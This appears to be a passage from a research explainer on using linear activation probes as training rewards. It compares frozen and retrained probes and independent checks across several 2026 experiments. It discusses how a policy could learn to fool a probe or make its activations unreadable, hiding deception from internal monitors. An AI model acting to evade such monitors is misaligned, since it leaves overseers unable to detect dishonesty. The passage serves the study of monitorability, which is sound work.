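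When the probe reads a frozen copy of the model, as in the Goodfire experiment, the reward depends only on the text. This arguably satisfies Mowshowitz's rule, because the probe then scores the final output, as a reward model does. Part of the warning still applies, because the policy may learn to write texts that the probe scores wrongly. The probe would then be less accurate on that policy's texts, even though the network it reads hasn't changed.

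Byrnes draws a similar distinction from the human brain. People feel for a friend just because they believe the friend is suffering, so something in the brain must compute a reward from beliefs. Byrnes argues that this reward changes what a person wants without directly changing the beliefs it was computed from. Language models don't store wants and beliefs separately, so Byrnes agrees with Mowshowitz that straightforward training on their internals is almost certainly a bad idea. A frozen copy provides this kind of separation, because the reward updates one network and the probe reads another. Byrnes cautions that even the brain's arrangement can fail in less direct ways.

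People may still want to use the probe on the model after training, and the Goodfire results are encouraging. The system resolved about 55% of the false claims it caught, whether the reward probes read the starting model's activations or the trained model's. But the two models' predictions were very similar, with an average KL divergence below 0.02 per token, so their activations may have been similar too.

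In a preliminary run for *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes worked almost perfectly on several models after reinforcement learning, but the activations of those models had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the originals. The paper left these results out of its main analysis because the models had changed too little to test whether a probe still works after a model changes.

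### Fixed or retrained probes

Nanda is more worried about methods that retrain the probe every hundred steps or so. A fixed probe may stop working, but researchers can probably train another afterwards. Repeated retraining may leave the model with activations that no simple probe can read. Nanda acknowledges that retraining would probably also make the reward more effective, as it did for image generators trained with Adv-GRPO.

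The toxicity results support the guess about fixed probes, since fresh ones worked well in both experiments. The worry about retraining has less support so far. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compared fixed probes with repeatedly updated ones, and used no other signal to improve the model's behaviour. With updated probes, the model scored higher on MASK, a test of honesty, and remained as useful as before. A fresh probe then detected dishonesty about as well as one trained on the original model. The same was true of a second set of runs, which targeted compliance with harmful requests.

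This result contradicts a rule against all training on activations, as the paper argues. Longer or stronger training could still cause the damage that Nanda describes. A fresh probe also learns from labelled examples, so it can show only that the labelled kind of dishonesty is still readable from the activations.

### Keeping one check unused

A developer who trains on a probe reading needs another measure to tell whether the behaviour improved. The table compares the setups on this point and the previous two.

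| Training run | Activations that the probe reads | Probe during training | Other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | Frozen starting model | Fixed | Gemini with web search, some checks by hand |
| Wehner and Fritz, choosing replies | Starting model | Fixed | Text classifier, fresh probes |
| Wehner and Fritz, penalty | Model in training | Fixed | Text classifier, fresh probes |
| *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* | Model in training | Repeatedly updated | Honesty test, fresh probes |

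Some of these checks are less independent than they look, because Gemini and the text classifier also labelled the examples that the probes learned from. Setting aside a few probes as a check has the same weakness. All ten toxicity probes learned from the same classifier's labels, so they could make the same mistakes about what counts as toxic even though their weights differ, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.25. Wehner and Fritz take this low similarity as a sign that the probes are unlikely to share the same faults.

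People can check for false claims and toxic replies without looking inside the model, by searching the web or reading the text. Probes would be most valuable for detecting deception that leaves no trace in the text, but the only other way to check for such deception may be a second internal reading. Mowshowitz's warning applies most strongly here, because a developer who trains on every available reading has nothing left to test the result with. Even for toxicity, Wehner and Fritz could not determine whether using a probe to choose replies had removed the toxic reasoning or only the toxic text.
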